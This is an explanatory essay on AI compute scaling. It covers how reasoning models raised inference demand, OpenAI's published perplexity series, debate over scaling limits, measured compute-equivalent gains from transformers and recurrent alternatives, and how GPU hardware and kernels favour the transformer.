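### How reasoning models changed the demand for compute

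Larger pre-training runs went out of favour for a time. Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies no longer saw enough return from them. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which disappointed many people when it came out in February 2025, seemed to confirm this. But the article argues that the race to scale up pre-training isn't over.

Meanwhile, developers put more compute into reinforcement learning and into generating long chains of thought when models are used. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, though the timing doesn't prove they caused it. Still, it shows that overall progress need not slow when one use of compute gives disappointing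 results.

Answering users with long chains of reasoning can take far more compute than training the model. At two operations per token for each parameter in use, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations for a 20,000-token chain, not counting attention. A billion such answers a day would use as much compute in five days as all of the model's pre-training. A company with that many users has to choose between serving them and training its next model, so it can run short of compute even while it adds chips quickly.

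### OpenAI's record of its base models

In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence on whether pre-training has stalled. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured this loss on code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot.

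| Model | Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| A later model | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | about 0.68–0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

The improvement was uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi writes that the scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but have fallen quickly since GPT-5.3. In late 2025, the flat stretch could have looked like a ceiling on what transformers learn from text. Pachocki attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automated research.

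Part of the flat stretch may come from the way OpenAI measured it. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the series doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as before would see its loss per token rise from 0.91 to 0.91/0.9, or 1.01, and would appear to have got worse. An uncorrected change could have hidden real progress. Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. thezvi doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small.

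Microsoft has since tested its own MAI-2 Base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and reported 0.819, which it considers close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can now compare models from two companies, but they can't tell why the scores are so close without details of both models.

Pachocki infers that new capabilities come mainly from lowering perplexity, and he proposes that companies agree not to go below certain values until they can monitor their models better. thezvi objects that perplexity scores and mathematical ability may simply have improved over the same period. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

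The main problem with using the test to look for a ceiling is that OpenAI changed many things from one model to the next. A lower loss could come from more parameters, more training text, a different architecture or a better training procedure, and the company published only the result. The choice of data matters especially here, because a model trained on more code will predict code better. Pachocki himself calls the test a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

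It is also unknown how much of the loss is irreducible. If the irreducible loss for this code is 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of GPT-4's reducible loss. If it is 0.3, the fall removed about a quarter. Under Liu and Gore's hypothesis that reducible loss falls with the sixth root of compute, the fall would correspond to about 53 times as much compute in the first case and about 5 times as much in the second. The series shows that pre-training was still improving in 2026, but we can't tell from it whether a better architecture supplied most of the gain or none of it.

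### The case against further scaling

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that reports every five years, reached a more pessimistic conclusion the same month. According to the summary in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), its 2026 report credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI since 2021 but warns that the approach is running into limits of data and compute. The panel sees the frontier moving towards reasoning and computation at the time of use because, according to Constantin, new, high-quality data is running short and compute for the leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend more on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

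This is the judgment of 12 experts answering a standing set of questions, so it is weaker evidence than a measured slowdown would be. The panel attributes the limit to compute and data rather than to the transformer. It also expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues, so it isn't forecasting a halt.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who sat on the panel, goes further in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). She argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, and that small models now often beat much larger ones. One of her examples is Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version, which outperforms Falcon 180B, a model from the previous year with more than 22 times as many parameters.

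The difference in compute is much smaller than the 22-fold difference in parameters. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND rule. Meta trained the small Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, or about a fifth as many. That saving is still large, and it supports Hooker's claim that compute alone doesn't determine performance. But both models are transformers, so her example also shows that developers can make large gains without replacing the architecture.

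Hooker's essay also makes a social argument. As Dubach relates it in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, the cost of compute pushed universities out of leading AI research, and companies stopped publishing to protect their advantage. Dubach expects diminishing returns to make algorithms, data quality and new architectures more valuable, which researchers can explore without a billion-dollar budget.

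Scale is still useful when methods improve. A company that learns to train a model with a fifth of the compute can use the same method on its largest computer to train an even better model. Hooker's examples show that old models used more compute than they needed, but not how much a new model would gain from ten times more.

### When a better method moves the limit

Suppose that some capability needs 10²⁹ operations with present methods. In late 2026 the largest affordable training run takes 10²⁷, and this grows 2.5 times a year until late 2030, when a shortage of power stops it. The largest run will then be

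10²⁷ × 2.5⁴ ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁸ operations

This is less than half of what the capability needs, so developers never reach it. Most people would say that compute had run out.

Now suppose someone finds an architecture that needs a tenth of the compute. The capability then takes 10²⁸ operations, and developers have enough compute for it after log 10/log 2.5 years, or about two and a half, in the middle of 2029. The old architecture now looks like the obstacle. By the two-sided test, both explanations are correct, because either more power stations or the better architecture would have removed the limit. Better training data with the same tenfold effect would also have removed it.

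The saving can also make text run short sooner. If the new architecture needs a tenth of the compute to process each token at a given model size, but learns no more from each token, developers can train as if they had ten times the compute. At a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, they will want √10, or 3.2, times as much text. With compute growing 2.5 times a year, they will run out of text two and a half years earlier than they would have with the old architecture. To relieve both shortages, a new architecture would have to learn more from each token as well as use less compute.

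## How much a change of architecture has been measured to matter

The tenfold saving in that example was an assumption. Researchers measure the actual saving from a change of architecture by training different networks on the same text and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. They call the ratio a compute-equivalent gain. If an old network needs 10¹⁸ operations to reach some loss and a new one needs 2 × 10¹⁷, the new one has a gain of 5.

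When developers balance parameters and data well, the scaling law simplifies to

L(C) = E + A/Cᵃ

where C is the training compute. As with the separate terms for size and data, a lower coefficient A keeps the gain at 5 at every scale, while a higher exponent a makes it grow with compute.

### Changing one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. "Algorithms" here covers architecture, training procedure and the balance of parameters and data.

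In one experiment, researchers started with a transformer that had 3.6 million parameters and current design choices. They replaced one component at a time with an alternative and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Current choice and its alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling vectors before each block, not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, not plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
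| Rotary position encoding, not the 2017 model's sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| A gated feed-forward block (SwiGLU), not a simpler one (GeLU) | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | less than 1.05 |

The combined gain from these changes is smaller than the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together to approximate the 2017 transformer, multiplying the separate estimates predicted a 3.55-fold gain for the modern version, but they measured only 1.33-fold from the fitted curves, or 2.7-fold from individual training runs. They attribute the gap to designers fitting components to one another, so that an old component hurts performance more in a modern network than in its original one.

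The complete modern transformer had a gain of 7.9 over an LSTM at this loss. Including estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts layers, better data and better tokenizers brings the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

### LSTMs and transformers at growing scale

Gundlach and colleagues suspected that the missing gains appear only at larger scale. They trained modern transformers and 2017-style transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They trained all three on the same collection of web pages and tuned the learning rates separately for each. The exponents below are for the reducible loss, with the floor E set at 1.9.

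| Network | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times as much |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | about 2,400 times as much |
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times as much |

The two transformers improve with compute at nearly the same rate, so the later components mainly changed the coefficient. The LSTM improves more slowly. To reach a total loss of 5.3, it needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer, and to reach 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. On the fitted curves, this ratio grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

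The authors then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023. There they estimate a total gain over the LSTM of about 3,360, made up of three factors:

- 352 from replacing the LSTM with a 2017-style transformer
- 3.7 from dividing compute between parameters and text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, instead of following an earlier rule by Kaplan and colleagues that favoured larger models and less text
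- 2.6 from everything else, including an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers

Because the factors multiply, the paper compares their logarithms. The change of architecture and the better division of compute, whose effects depend on scale, together make up 88% of the total. Only the first is an architectural change, and it makes up 72% of the total.

These curves also show how an efficiency limit can start to look like a ceiling at larger scales. An LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute to match a well-proportioned 2017-style transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations. That is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, less than Meta used to train Llama 3. To match the same kind of transformer trained with as much compute as Llama 3, an LSTM would need about 7 × 10²⁹ operations, almost 20,000 times what Meta used and more than anyone can supply.

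### How far the extrapolation holds

By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 estimate extends the curves by a factor of about 65,000, so a small error in a slope becomes a large error in the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the transformer's and LSTM's exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. The conclusion that the gap widens is therefore much more reliable than any estimate of its size in 2023.

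The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. It had a single layer, because two-layer versions did worse at every size tested. The largest model has 20.5 million parameters, but 19.3 million of them are in the table of token vectors (50,257 tokens with 384 entries each), leaving about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The training signal reached back only 32 tokens. Transformers have had years of tuning, whereas the authors found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and accept that a thorough search for better settings might improve the LSTM's exponent.

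When Gundlach and colleagues let the floor E vary instead of fixing it, their estimates of E were close to 1.9 for all three families. If transformers could never match the ideal predictor, their floor might have differed from the LSTM's. But these networks all had losses above 4, and the fitting program could only choose values of E between 1.3 and 2.2, so the agreement is weak evidence about what happens near the floor.

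### Why exponents might be fixed

Liu and Gore base their case for fixed exponents on splitting the reducible loss into three parts, each with its own mechanism:

L = L₀ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

L₀ is the floor, m is the network's width, and ℓ is its number of layers. Training time, τ, is the sum of the learning rates of all the steps, so a step with a larger learning rate counts for more.

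The training-time part comes from the softmax. In most contexts only a few tokens are plausible, so the network has to learn sharply peaked probabilities. As it approaches them, the softmax becomes strongly non-linear and the gradients shrink, which slows learning. In Liu and Gore's analysis, this slowdown produces the cube root regardless of the details of the text.

The part of the loss that depends on width arises because a network represents far more concepts than its vectors have entries. The directions that stand for different concepts must therefore overlap and interfere with each other. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, which suggests why doubling the width would halve this part of the loss.

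Evidence from language models favours averaging as the explanation for how loss falls with depth. Liu and Gore cite evidence that neighbouring layers make similar small corrections, rather than each building on a finished result from the one before. If their errors are independent, averaging over twice as many layers halves the squared error. In a simplified model where the layers instead approximate one smooth process together, the part of the loss that depends on depth would fall with the cube of depth, so doubling the number of layers would divide it by eight.

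Under these three rules, halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much compute. Doubling both width and depth halves the two size parts of the loss, but it multiplies the parameter count by eight, because that count grows with m²ℓ. Halving the training part takes eight times as much training time, and so about eight times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the total increase is 8 × 8, or 64-fold.

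Coefficients can still make a large difference. Solving the same equations for compute shows that the amount needed for a given loss is proportional to

c_m² × c_ℓ × c_D³

where c_D is the training coefficient expressed in tokens. An architecture that halved the depth coefficient would have a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Halving the width coefficient would be worth 4, halving the training coefficient 8, and halving all three 64. An architecture could therefore bring a very large improvement without changing any exponent.

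### Fits to three families of transformers

Liu and Gore checked the formula against three sets of models. One set, Pythia, has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For four of those sizes, they fitted the training-time exponent and got values between 0.31 and 0.37, close to one third. The evidence on width and depth is weaker because it comes from only the six largest models.

The Chinchilla runs, as Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed them, cover more model shapes. They agree with all three rules once the fit excludes runs with too little training. The third family, Farseer, fits a combined size exponent of one third, but its models always grow in width and depth by the same proportion, so its data cannot separate the effect of width from that of depth.

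Under the fitted Chinchilla coefficients, a model's best width is about 64 times its number of layers. Width-to-depth ratios from 20 to 180 raise the reducible loss by less than 5% above its minimum, which may be why changing a model's shape has usually made little difference.

All of these models are transformers, and the main fits assume the exponents rather than estimating them. The fits support the claim that transformers share a set of exponents, but they don't test whether other architectures share them too. Other theorists trace the exponents to the statistics of language. If some patterns are common and others progressively rarer, a model that learns the common ones first will also follow a power law. Liu and Gore suggest that this accounts for the power law early in training and that the softmax accounts for it later.

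Liu and Gore also believe that training steps matter more than fresh text, and that developers with a large and varied collection could keep improving a model by reusing it. Experiments cannot easily separate the two effects, because a model that sees each token once needs more tokens to take more steps. The experiments on repeated text described earlier support their view for the first few passes, but not indefinitely.

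### Whether the two studies conflict

The reported values of the compute exponent seem incompatible. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for modern transformers, but Liu and Gore's theory requires 1/6, or about 0.167. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants imply about 0.15, and Besiroglu and colleagues' refit implies 0.18.

Size may explain the difference. Liu and Gore's formula applies to large, well-trained networks. They dropped the Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters from their fits for width and depth because those models were too small. Every network that Gundlach and colleagues trained is even smaller. Different text and tokenizers also affect the exponent.

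Gundlach and colleagues found almost no change in exponent from 2017-style to modern transformers. Liu and Gore similarly expect mixture-of-experts layers and looped transformers to keep the same exponents unless they alter the underlying mechanisms. They call models with the same exponents a universality class and allow for other classes with better or worse exponents. The LSTM might belong to a different class from the transformer. A one-layer LSTM grows only in width, so any part of its loss that only depth can reduce would never shrink. But the LSTM also ends in a softmax, so its training-time exponent should be one third as well. Nobody has trained LSTMs large enough to test these predictions.

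### A modern recurrent network

Recurrent networks can do better than the old LSTM. Fichtl and colleagues explain that its successor, xLSTM, stores its state as a matrix instead of a single vector. Its main version drops the non-linear step between tokens, which allows parallel training, as in state-space models.

Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared xLSTM with transformers in 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, using 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² operations. The largest runs used more compute than the level to which Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate. The transformers used the Llama 2 design, with ordinary attention and no mixture-of-experts layers.

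xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget in the comparison, probably because its recurrent update takes less computation than attention, which leaves more for the rest of the network. For a given budget, the best xLSTM had more parameters than the best transformer but trained on a similar number of tokens. When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against model size for the best models of both kinds, the points fell close to a single line. Parameters therefore seem about equally useful in either design, and xLSTM's advantage seems to come from having more of them for the same compute.

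xLSTM's advantage grew as the training texts got longer, from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Once trained, it also took 30 to 50% less time than a transformer of the same size to produce its first token, given a 16,000-token prompt on a single chip. After that, its speed did not depend on the length of the prompt.

With 22 training tokens per parameter, the total loss fell with almost equal exponents, 0.050 for transformers and 0.047 for xLSTM. The transformer's exponent was also slightly higher at all four larger ratios where the study reports both. If that difference is real, xLSTM's lead shrinks by about 0.7% of the loss with each tenfold increase in compute. These exponents are lower than the others in this section because they describe the total loss, including the floor. Where the reducible loss makes up 30% of the total, an exponent of 1/6 for the reducible loss would appear as 0.05 for the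 total. The result is therefore compatible with Liu and Gore's theory and suggests that the theory may apply beyond transformers.

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the lead. Several of the authors work for NXAI, the company that publishes the xLSTM code, and both kinds of model used a training recipe derived from an earlier xLSTM. The baseline lacks the mixture-of-experts layers and compressed attention of a model like DeepSeek-V4. Beck and colleagues measured only loss, which could hide the trouble that models with a fixed-size state have copying long passages. One response to that weakness is a hybrid model that keeps some attention layers, but they left hybrids for later work.

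LSTMs fall further behind transformers as compute grows, but the recurrent design in this study keeps pace with them, so recurrence alone does not explain why the older networks fall behind.

### Ten architectures compared in 2022

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues made a broader comparison at Google. They trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same web text. The table gives the loss for four of the architectures at three sizes.

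| Architecture | 16–19 million parameters | 210–223 million | 2.2–2.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer, found by automated search | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.55 |
| Funnel Transformer, which shortens the sequence between layers | 2.58 | 1.83 | 1.61 |
| Lightweight convolutions, which combine nearby positions | 2.50 | 1.95 | 1.75 |

At the smallest size, the Evolved Transformer was slightly ahead of the plain transformer, and the convolutional network was close behind. At the largest size, both were clearly behind the plain transformer, although they used more computation per pass. A laboratory that tested only small models could have chosen the wrong design.

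Performer replaces attention with an approximation whose compute grows only in proportion to text length. Between 220 and 740 million parameters, its loss fell only from 2.23 to 2.16, while the transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61. Across all measures, Tay and colleagues found that the plain transformer generally improved fastest with scale, even where another design had the lower loss. The looped Universal Transformer was among the designs that proved hard to scale.

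Two architectures with the same loss can also differ in what they learn from later training. The largest Funnel Transformer and a plain transformer a quarter of its size both reached a loss of 1.61. After further training on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the Funnel Transformer scored 68.0 and the plain transformer scored 78.3. A compute-equivalent gain based on loss would not measure this difference.

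The study predates Mamba and xLSTM, and its models process the input with one half of the network and generate the output with the other, unlike most current chatbots. Every model was also trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones did not get the additional text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. Performer, whose compute grows in proportion to the length of the input, scaled badly in the study, but xLSTM's later results show that a network with this property does not always scale badly.

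### Estimates of the rate of progress

If gains from better algorithms depend on scale, algorithms may not improve at a single rate. Ho and colleagues' estimate corresponds to a 2.8-fold gain per year, while Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation gives a 2.1-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2025 note by Whitfill, who argues that correcting a bias in the historical data could reduce the total gain by about a factor of ten. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, they estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress gave perhaps a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to ten years of hardware progress.

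The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts transformer with a larger compute budget each year, without improving the method. The gain over a dense transformer stays at 2, so progress is zero by that measure, but the gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year because the LSTM falls further behind as budgets rise. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, suggests that some apparent algorithmic progress is an effect of growing compute.

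Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this finding as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is an unreliable guide to the future, and moderate evidence that restricting algorithms without restricting compute would be ineffective. If a shortage of chips or power stopped training runs from growing, gains of this kind would stop growing too.

These figures exclude gains made after pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although those models cost more to run. This estimated gain is larger than the 7.9-fold gain of the modern transformer over the LSTM in the small experiments, and developers achieved it without replacing the transformer.

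### A second improvement of the same size

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 scale. Ho and colleagues estimate 60-fold, and Sanderson and colleagues estimate 20- to 50-fold for training runs of around 10¹⁹ operations. If the largest training runs grow 2.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a 77-fold gain equals almost five years of growth. A twofold gain, like the one assumed for mixture-of-experts layers, equals about nine months.

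A successor could achieve this through its coefficients alone. In Liu and Gore's formula, it would have to cut all three roughly in half.

A successor could also raise the exponent, as the transformer appears to have done. The transformer's exponent was about 1.4 times the LSTM's, so the same proportional increase would take it from 0.093 to about 0.13. If the successor matched the transformer at 10¹⁸ operations, an amount of compute within reach of a university, then at 10²⁷ operations it would equal a transformer trained with about 3,000 times as much compute. This assumes that both curves stay straight and that there is enough text.

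Researchers would not need a training run of that size to notice the successor's advantage. A hundredfold increase in compute divides the transformer's reducible loss by about 1.5, and it would divide the successor's by 1.8. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, which date from 2017. But researchers would have to compare slopes over a range of sizes, because a design with a better exponent can have a higher loss at small sizes. xLSTM's slope is no steeper than the transformer's, and in Tay and colleagues' comparison the plain transformer generally had the steepest slope.

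## How hardware favours one family of architectures

Compute-equivalent gains count arithmetic operations, but developers pay for chip time. Chips perform some operations hundreds of times faster than others, so an architecture that needs less arithmetic can still take longer to train. If the transformer leads because it suits the chips that companies own, a better architecture may already exist but have gone unnoticed because it runs too slowly on those chips.

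### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) named this problem. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's oldest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a mechanical design that could in theory run any program. Babbage never built it, partly because he could not make the parts precisely enough. When electronics made such machines practical about a century later, engineers had to rediscover several of his ideas.

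Hooker's main example is the neural network. By 1989 researchers had trained convolutional networks with backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust each weight, but deep networks did not win wide acceptance until the 2010s. Hooker blames the central processing units (CPUs) of the time, which handled complicated instructions well but fetched data from memory through a single narrow channel, whereas neural networks need vast numbers of simple multiplications. Most of the specialized AI machines of the 1980s and early 1990s didn't help, because their designers had built them for programs that apply explicit logical rules.

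The breakthrough came from graphics processing units (GPUs). Manufacturers had developed them for video games and animation, but they turned out to be good at multiplying matrices. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, Hooker writes, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but were awkward for writing neural networks, so most people who worked on networks used low-level languages such as C++.

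These cases don't isolate the effect of hardware. Researchers in 1990 also had much less computing power of any kind and no labelled image collection as large as ImageNet, which appeared in 2009. Hooker admits it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines. The two cat-recognition projects are better evidence because the task stayed the same while the hardware changed.

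*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case in machine translation. From 2005 Google built translation systems from tables of phrases and counts of short word sequences, and by 2007 it was training them on 2 trillion tokens. Other researchers added a small neural network to such a system in 2006, and the idea of a network that encodes one sentence and decodes another dates from 1997. Neither attracted much interest until GPUs became powerful enough. Neural systems then swept the annual translation contest within two years, and Google Translate switched to them in 2016. The older method had improved steadily with more data for a decade, but that was no evidence that it was the best method.

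### Operations per byte

How well an architecture fits today's chips depends largely on how often the chip can reuse a number after fetching it from memory. Arithmetic intensity measures this reuse as the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves between the chip and its main memory. Nvidia's H100, a GPU widely used for AI, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second in its matrix units and move 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so a program needs an intensity of at least about 295 operations per byte to run the matrix units at full speed. At lower intensities, the matrix units are idle part of the time because data arrives too slowly.

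Most of a network's work consists of multiplying vectors by a matrix of weights. Suppose a program multiplies B vectors, each with n entries, by an n × n matrix. This takes 2Bn² operations. At two bytes per number, the program reads 2n² bytes for the matrix and 2Bn for the vectors, and writes 2Bn for the results, so

operations per byte = 2Bn² / (2n² + 4Bn) = Bn / (n + 2B)

With n = 4,096, the result depends heavily on how many vectors the program can multiply at once.

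| Task | Vectors at once (B) | Operations per byte | Highest possible share of the H100's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a transformer layer on 64 texts of 8,192 tokens | 524,288 | 2,040 | 100% |
| Multiplying two 4,096-wide matrices | 4,096 | 1,365 | 100% |
| One step of a recurrent layer on 64 texts | 64 | 62 | 21% |
| Writing one token for one user | 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| One step of an elementwise recurrence | – | 0.25 | 0.08% |

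During training, a transformer processes every position of every text in a batch at once, so each weight it fetches from memory is used on half a million vectors. An ordinary recurrent layer can process only one vector from each text at a time, and it may have to fetch the same weight matrix again at every step. Training on about 345 texts at once would let the recurrent layer run at the chip's full speed, but beyond some batch size a network learns less from each token.

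The last row is a simpler recurrence in which each entry of the state changes separately:

new state = a × old state + x

Each state update takes one multiplication and one addition. The program reads three two-byte numbers and writes one, so it moves eight bytes for two operations. Software can avoid some of this traffic by keeping the state on the chip. Even then, the matrix units can't perform this kind of calculation, and the H100's ordinary units perform only about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, 7% of the matrix units' peak.

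Transformers suit these chips much less well when generating text. To produce one token for a single user, the chip fetches all the weights, so serving software groups users together. In its 2024 launch post, the chip company Etched gives an example using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, in which one batch combines a user's 2,048-token prompt with the next token for 127 other users. By Etched's figures, the batch takes 304 trillion operations and loads about 212 gigabytes, or roughly 1,400 operations per byte.

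Grouping users' requests helps with the weights, which all users share, but each user has separate keys and values. As texts get longer, fetching these takes a larger share of the time. A recurrent model fetches only a state of fixed size, which is why xLSTM's writing speed did not depend on the length of the prompt. So the same chip can favour a transformer in training and a recurrent model in use.

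### Attention and recurrence redesigned for the chip

Early transformer software did not use GPUs well either. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each attention head computes a table of up to 67 million scores, which takes 134 megabytes at two bytes each. A straightforward program writes this table to memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes out the resulting attention weights, and reads those back to combine the values. These four transfers move 537 megabytes, while the queries, keys, values and outputs together take only about 8 megabytes with vectors of 128 entries. The program performs about 63 operations per byte, so memory bandwidth limits the H100 to 21% of its peak speed.

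Tri Dao and colleagues removed most of this traffic in 2022 with FlashAttention. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) gives it as an example of software shaped by the way chips access memory. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit on the chip and never writes out the whole table. The softmax divides by a sum over all the scores, which isn't complete until the last block, so the program keeps a running sum and corrects its earlier results as it goes. If the first block contains scores of 2 and 1, the sum of their exponentials is 10.11. A score of 0 in the next block raises the sum to 11.11, so the program multiplies its earlier result by 10.11/11.11 and adds the new value's contribution.

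FlashAttention produces the same output as the standard program, apart from rounding. In a test on Nvidia's older A100 chip, it performed 13% more arithmetic because it recalculated some scores instead of storing them, but it moved about a ninth as much data and finished in less than a fifth of the time. Dao and colleagues observed that many approximations to attention, which need fewer operations, had saved little or no time because their designers had ignored memory traffic. Better software for the existing design thus removed part of the reason for replacing it.

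With Mamba-2, by contrast, Dao and Albert Gu changed the network itself in 2024. The original Mamba updates its state mostly through elementwise operations. In simplified form, Mamba-2 computes

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ and yₜ = cₜ·hₜ

where x is the input, h is the state, y is the output, and b and c are vectors. Substituting each state into the next gives

yₜ = Σₛ (aₛ₊₁ × … × aₜ)(cₜ·bₛ)xₛ, for all s up to t

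This resembles attention without the softmax. The vector c acts as a query, b as a key and x as a value, and the product of the a's reduces the weight of older tokens. The program can split a text of 8,192 tokens into, for example, 128 blocks of 64, compute all the dot products within each block by matrix multiplication, and carry only the state from one block to the next.

To make this work efficiently, Dao and Gu had to simplify the update. In Mamba, different entries of the state can fade at different rates, whereas in Mamba-2 a single number, a, sets the rate for a whole group. They reported that the new layer ran two to eight times as fast and allowed a much larger state. The simpler update is also further from the full matrices that can track shuffled objects, an example of the parallelism tradeoff described earlier. Dao and Gu accepted a less flexible network because it ran faster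 on existing chips, the kind of choice Hooker's essay describes.

### Capsule networks and the missing kernels

A chip's speed also depends on kernels, the small programs that carry out particular operations on it. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) argue that AI chips encourage engineers to optimize a few large kernels to an extreme degree. Programming tools are then built around those kernels, and operations that don't match one run slowly. They describe a chain of assumptions from the hardware up to the programming language. In their view, systems researchers keep speeding up five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder to try.

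Their example is the capsule network, a design for recognizing images. Each capsule outputs a short vector. The vector's length represents how likely it is that an object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as orientation. A "squashing" function shortens a vector of length r to r²/(1 + r²), so a length of 3 becomes 0.9 and a length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01. The network then sends each capsule's output mainly to later capsules whose other inputs agree with it, and repeats this routing several times. The designers of capsule networks hoped to make networks better at handling rotated objects and the relation of parts to wholes.

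According to Hooker, capsule networks run reasonably well on CPUs, but their performance collapses on GPUs and Google's TPU chips. The small size of their matrices helps to explain this. The original capsule network multiplies vectors of 8 entries by many separate 8 × 16 matrices. For B images, each matrix requires 256B operations, and the program moves 48B + 256 bytes. However large B becomes, the program performs fewer than 5.4 operations per byte moved, which limits an H100 to less than 2% of its peak speed. A custom kernel could do better by keeping intermediate results on the chip, but writing one takes skilled work that few people will do for an unproven idea.

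None of this shows that capsule networks would have beaten the alternatives, and Hooker leaves that question open. Her point is that cost may lead researchers to stop exploring an idea before they learn how good it is.

### Recipes, serving software and skills

Transformers also benefit from the years developers have spent finding learning rates, starting weights and normalization methods that suit them. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggested that such components work best in the combinations that designers chose. A new architecture tested with a transformer's settings may therefore look worse than it is.

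According to Etched, AI companies have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on making GPUs run transformers efficiently, and every popular serving library contains special transformer kernels. These libraries let a customer change a model's size easily but not its basic operations. The largest AI companies instead employ engineers to tune kernels by hand. These engineers even work out which parts of a chip's storage connect fastest to its matrix units.

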